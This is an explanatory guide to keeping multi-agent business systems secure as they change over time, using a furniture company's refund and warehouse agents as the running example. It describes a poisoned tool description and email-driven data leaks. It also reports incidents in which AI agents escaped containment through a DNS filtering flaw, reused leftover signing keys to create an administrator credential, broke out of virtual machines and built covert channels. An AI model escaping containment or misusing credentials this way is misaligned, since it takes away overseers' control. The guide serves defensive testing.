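The courier adds a sentence to the description of its delivery lookup tool, asking callers to include the customer's order history so that the courier can settle disputes faster. The refund agent starts sending order histories to the courier. The model's provider releases a new version that misreads "left with neighbour" more often. An administrator who wants to send newsletters lets the mail service accept any address, so the refund agent can now email any address too. The warehouse team writes a program that ships a replacement whenever a ticket's complaint type is "never arrived". The payment interface refunds a missing table only if the courier has marked it as lost, but the warehouse's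 program has no such check, so a customer can now get a second table by lying about the delivery.

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output, a change like the warehouse's. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, or from someone not realising that a system matters for security.

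### Changes that should reopen the review

Programs can detect most of these changes.

| Change | How to detect it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier edits a tool's description or inputs | The tool's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one | Keep the tool off until its owner approves the new text |
| Someone edits an agent's standing instructions | The live text differs from the approved copy | Restore the approved copy |
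| The model changes | The version name changes, or the agent makes more mistakes on a fixed set of cases | Rerun the tests |
| A permission widens | A nightly comparison shows that a token allows more than it should | Narrow it again unless its owner approves |
| A new connection appears | A trace includes a caller or destination that isn't on the map | Search the map for new paths |
| Another team starts using an agent's output | The team needs its own token to read it | Ask what the team will do with it |
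| A supplier adds a subcontractor | Usually only the supplier can report this | Review the assumptions about that supplier |
| Something goes wrong, or nearly does | An incident report | Add a test for the failure |
| A year passes | The calendar | Check the whole map |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single comma gives a different string. When the payments team approves the courier's tool, a program saves a fingerprint of its name, description and input specification. The agent's host repeats the calculation whenever it loads the tool list, because a nightly check could leave a malicious description in use for most of a day. The fingerprint covers only the text, so it won't change if the courier changes only what its server does.

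The teams keep a file listing what each token should allow, and a program compares it with the token's current permissions in each service. The program should compare individual permissions rather than role names, because an administrator can add permissions to a role called "mail sender" without renaming it. If a service can't list permissions, the program can try a forbidden action on a test account to see whether the service blocks it.

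Updates to a model are harder to detect if the provider keeps the same name. To look for them, the company could repeat its test on 1,000 past deliveries every week. If the refund agent's mistakes rise from 20 to 40, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred comparisons. With only 100 deliveries, a rise from 2 to 4 mistakes could easily be due to chance.

A company should reopen the review after an incident, even if it has already fixed the flaw, because an attacker may have left something behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

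OpenAI uses some of the same triggers for its models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework requires an update if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk, and a formal review at least every 12 months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence about the hacking ability of an upcoming model, Astra, as one reason for stricter safeguards. A stronger model can make a containment assessment out of date even if the test environment stays the same. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

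### Threat models kept beside the code

Some teams now check the threat model whenever a developer proposes a code change. TITO, the scanner that the Cloud Security Alliance describes, compares the threats before and after the change and posts only new or materially different ones. It can block the change if a threat is severe enough. In a demonstration on an agent with five tools, a full scan took about three seconds and listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats.

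If the payments team adds a tool to the refund agent, its developers can see the new threats while still working on it. But the courier's new sentence, the model update and the wider mail permission don't appear in the agents' code, and the warehouse's program is in another team's repository. In February 2026, TITO's developers still planned to add alerts for changed tool registrations and outdated threat models. They say teams using TITO add more permission checks to their agents, but give no figures.

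### Turning a threat into a repeated test

Attackers can keep inventing new tricks, so it's more useful to test for the result that must never happen than for each trick. For example, a customer's email might make the refund agent send someone's order details to a stranger. To turn this threat into a security invariant, the analyst leaves out the trick, keeps the harmful effect and adds a limit that ordinary software can check.

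The result is the invariant "The refund agent can email only the address on the order", which the mail service can enforce by looking up the address. Here is a test for it:

1. Create a test order with mailbox A as its address. Set up a second mailbox, B, that isn't on any order.
2. Using the refund agent's credential but not its model, send a message about the order to A. It should arrive.
3. Try to send the message to B, first as the main recipient, then as a copied recipient, then as a hidden one. The mail service should refuse all three.
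4. With the same credential, try to change the order's address to B. The order database should refuse.
5. Wait ten minutes and check that B is empty.
6. If the mail service or database accepted anything it should have refused, or if B received a message, revoke the refund agent's mail token and notify the support and payments teams. If A received nothing, report that the test is broken.
7. Delete the test order.

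The test includes the message to A because B would also stay empty if the mail service were down, and the invariant would seem to hold. The test leaves out the model because, if the model didn't try to write to B, the test would miss a missing check in the mail service. The company can run the test every night and after any change to the agent, the mail service or the order database.

The invariant doesn't cover all of the original threat. A customer could get the agent to send another customer's details to the address on their own order, which the mail service would allow. The company therefore needs a second invariant, such as "While handling an order, the refund agent can read only that order."

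Another team can make an invariant useless without breaking it. Suppose the support team adds a web form that lets people change an order's email address without logging in. A stranger could enter their own address and then ask the refund agent about the order. The nightly test would still pass, because the agent would be emailing the address on the order. To find such combinations, OpenAI recommends having AI agents continuously try to break a system's most important invariants.

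### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

OpenAI strengthened its security after the July attack, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had proved insufficient by September. On 20 September, a research model exploited a mistake in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot.

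OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the first connection. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a run if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. A company should therefore test its shutdown controls as regularly as it tests its invariants.

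OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also had teams of its strongest agents attack the training environment, and published the results that month in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens and found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with a limited internet connection. Some escaped from their virtual machines. Others passed information between machines meant to be isolated, although most of the channels they used were slow. OpenAI fixed weaknesses in its own systems and worked with open-source maintainers on others.

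These results are good evidence that continued testing can find gaps that earlier reviews missed. They don't show how often an agent doing ordinary work would escape, because OpenAI had told these agents to look for weaknesses and given some of them source code. They also don't show how many gaps remain.

The tests now continue as part of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), several of the strongest models work together to try to reach the internet or cross the environment's boundaries. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, which gives it access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source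 code.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. The furniture company could similarly add a switch to the payment interface that rejects the refund agent's token.

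### Following one request across services

A trace is a record of one request's path through several services. When a customer's email arrives, the mail service gives it an identifier, such as T-58213. Each later service writes that identifier in its log and passes it on. The ticket store saves it with the ticket, so a program that reads the ticket hours later continues the same trace. Ordinary software should pass the identifier along, because a model might drop it or confuse it with another.

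Suppose a customer asks where their table is, and the triage agent files the complaint as "never arrived".

| Time | Service | Entry under T-58213 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Mail | A customer's message arrives |
| 09:01 | Triage agent | Creates ticket 881 with the type "never arrived" |
| 11:30 | Refund agent | Reads ticket 881 and looks up the delivery |
| 11:30 | Courier connection | Receives "left with neighbour at no. 14" |
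| 11:31 | Refund agent | Closes the ticket without a refund |
| 14:00 | Ticket store | The warehouse's program reads ticket 881 |
| 14:02 | Warehouse | Ships a replacement table |

Each team's log looks normal. Support created a ticket, payments correctly refused a refund, and the warehouse shipped a table for a missing delivery. Only the trace shows that the company sent a second table after the courier had reported delivering the first. It also shows a connection that isn't on the map. The ticket store records the 14:00 entry itself, so that entry would appear even if the warehouse team had never added tracing to its program.

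Agents' saved notes should include the identifier too. If a false note from March leads to a payment in May, an investigator can trace the payment back to the email that caused the false note. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* recommends recording the model, prompt, goal, tools, credentials, intermediate decisions, network paths and outside effects.

A trace shows what was in a prompt when an agent acted, but it doesn't show which part caused the action. If the refund agent read three tickets in one session, any of them might have influenced it. An investigator can test a ticket's influence by rerunning the session without it, but the result may vary from run to run.

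Traces can also become very large. If an agent's first prompt has 5,000 words and each of nine later calls adds 1,000, saving every prompt in full takes 95,000 words, while saving the first prompt and then only the additions takes 14,000. Somebody still has to read the traces. METR's investigation of the July attack took three people a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI model credits.

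Traces that contain customers' emails are another place private data can leak from. The company could delete the emails' text after a month and keep the identifiers for a year. An investigator in May could then still link the payment to the March email but couldn't read it.

A company's traces often end where its supplier's systems begin. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside an agent system's monitoring. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no shared identifier for the July attack and connected their investigations only a week later, by comparing stolen credentials and other evidence, such as the address of OpenAI's package service.

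METR depended on OpenAI for transcripts and returned in mid-August for a fuller set because the earlier one was incomplete.

### Who owns a shared path

Even when every connection on a map has an owner at each end, nobody may be responsible for the whole path. A sensible rule is to give that responsibility to the team that controls the final action, because that team can refuse to carry it out. The payments team would own paths that lead to refunds, the support team those that lead to outgoing mail, and the warehouse team those that lead to shipments. The path's owner receives the alerts, approves new connections and can switch the path off.

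Making the team that first receives the outside text responsible would work less well, because the support team can't know every way other teams will use its tickets. Support should still give each program that reads tickets a separate token, so that the warehouse team has to ask for access and support can tell them who writes the tickets.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require AI developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. This is a reasonable minimum for paths between companies, but every company could comply without anyone checking what the systems do together.

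A contract can cover part of the gap. The furniture company could ask the courier to give notice before it changes a tool or adds a subcontractor, report incidents within a fixed time, keep log entries with the shared identifier for 90 days, and allow agreed tests. The contract can also settle who pays for a loss, but it can't prevent an unannounced change. A small customer that can't negotiate with a large supplier has to rely more on its own fingerprints and limits.

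Incident reports can show what happened, which control failed and what other companies should test. OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog on 6 July, which let JFrog work on a fix for its other customers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's current policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. A company's report on its own incident is less reliable about who was to blame, because the company has an interest in the answer.

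### Alerts that nobody reads

Constant checks can produce so many alerts that people stop reading them. If the company used 50 outside tools and suppliers edited each tool's description once a month, someone would have to review about 600 changes a year, nearly all harmless. TITO's developers found that repeating known threats on every code change quickly led people to ignore the alerts, so the tool shows only the differences. Even so, it once produced 204 recommendations for a moderately complex agent.

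The best remedy is for software to apply the safe option by default, keeping a changed tool off and reverting a widened permission overnight. Whoever wants the change then has to ask for it and explain why, and they have a reason to follow up, unlike someone working through a queue of alerts. The company can also run the path search automatically and call a meeting only if a change creates a new route to a payment, an outgoing email or a shipment.

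A team can check whether it still notices changes to the system by making some deliberately. For example, someone could widen a test token's permissions once a month and record whether anyone responds. If the team misses four of ten such changes, it is probably missing real ones too, and it should remove alerts that never lead to action before adding new ones.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood the alert but let the test continue, so fewer alerts wouldn't have solved the problem. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. How much disruption such a rule causes depends on the system. Customers would hardly notice a half-hour pause in refunds, but a hospital that used agents to schedule urgent care would need people ready to take over before it could adopt the same rule.
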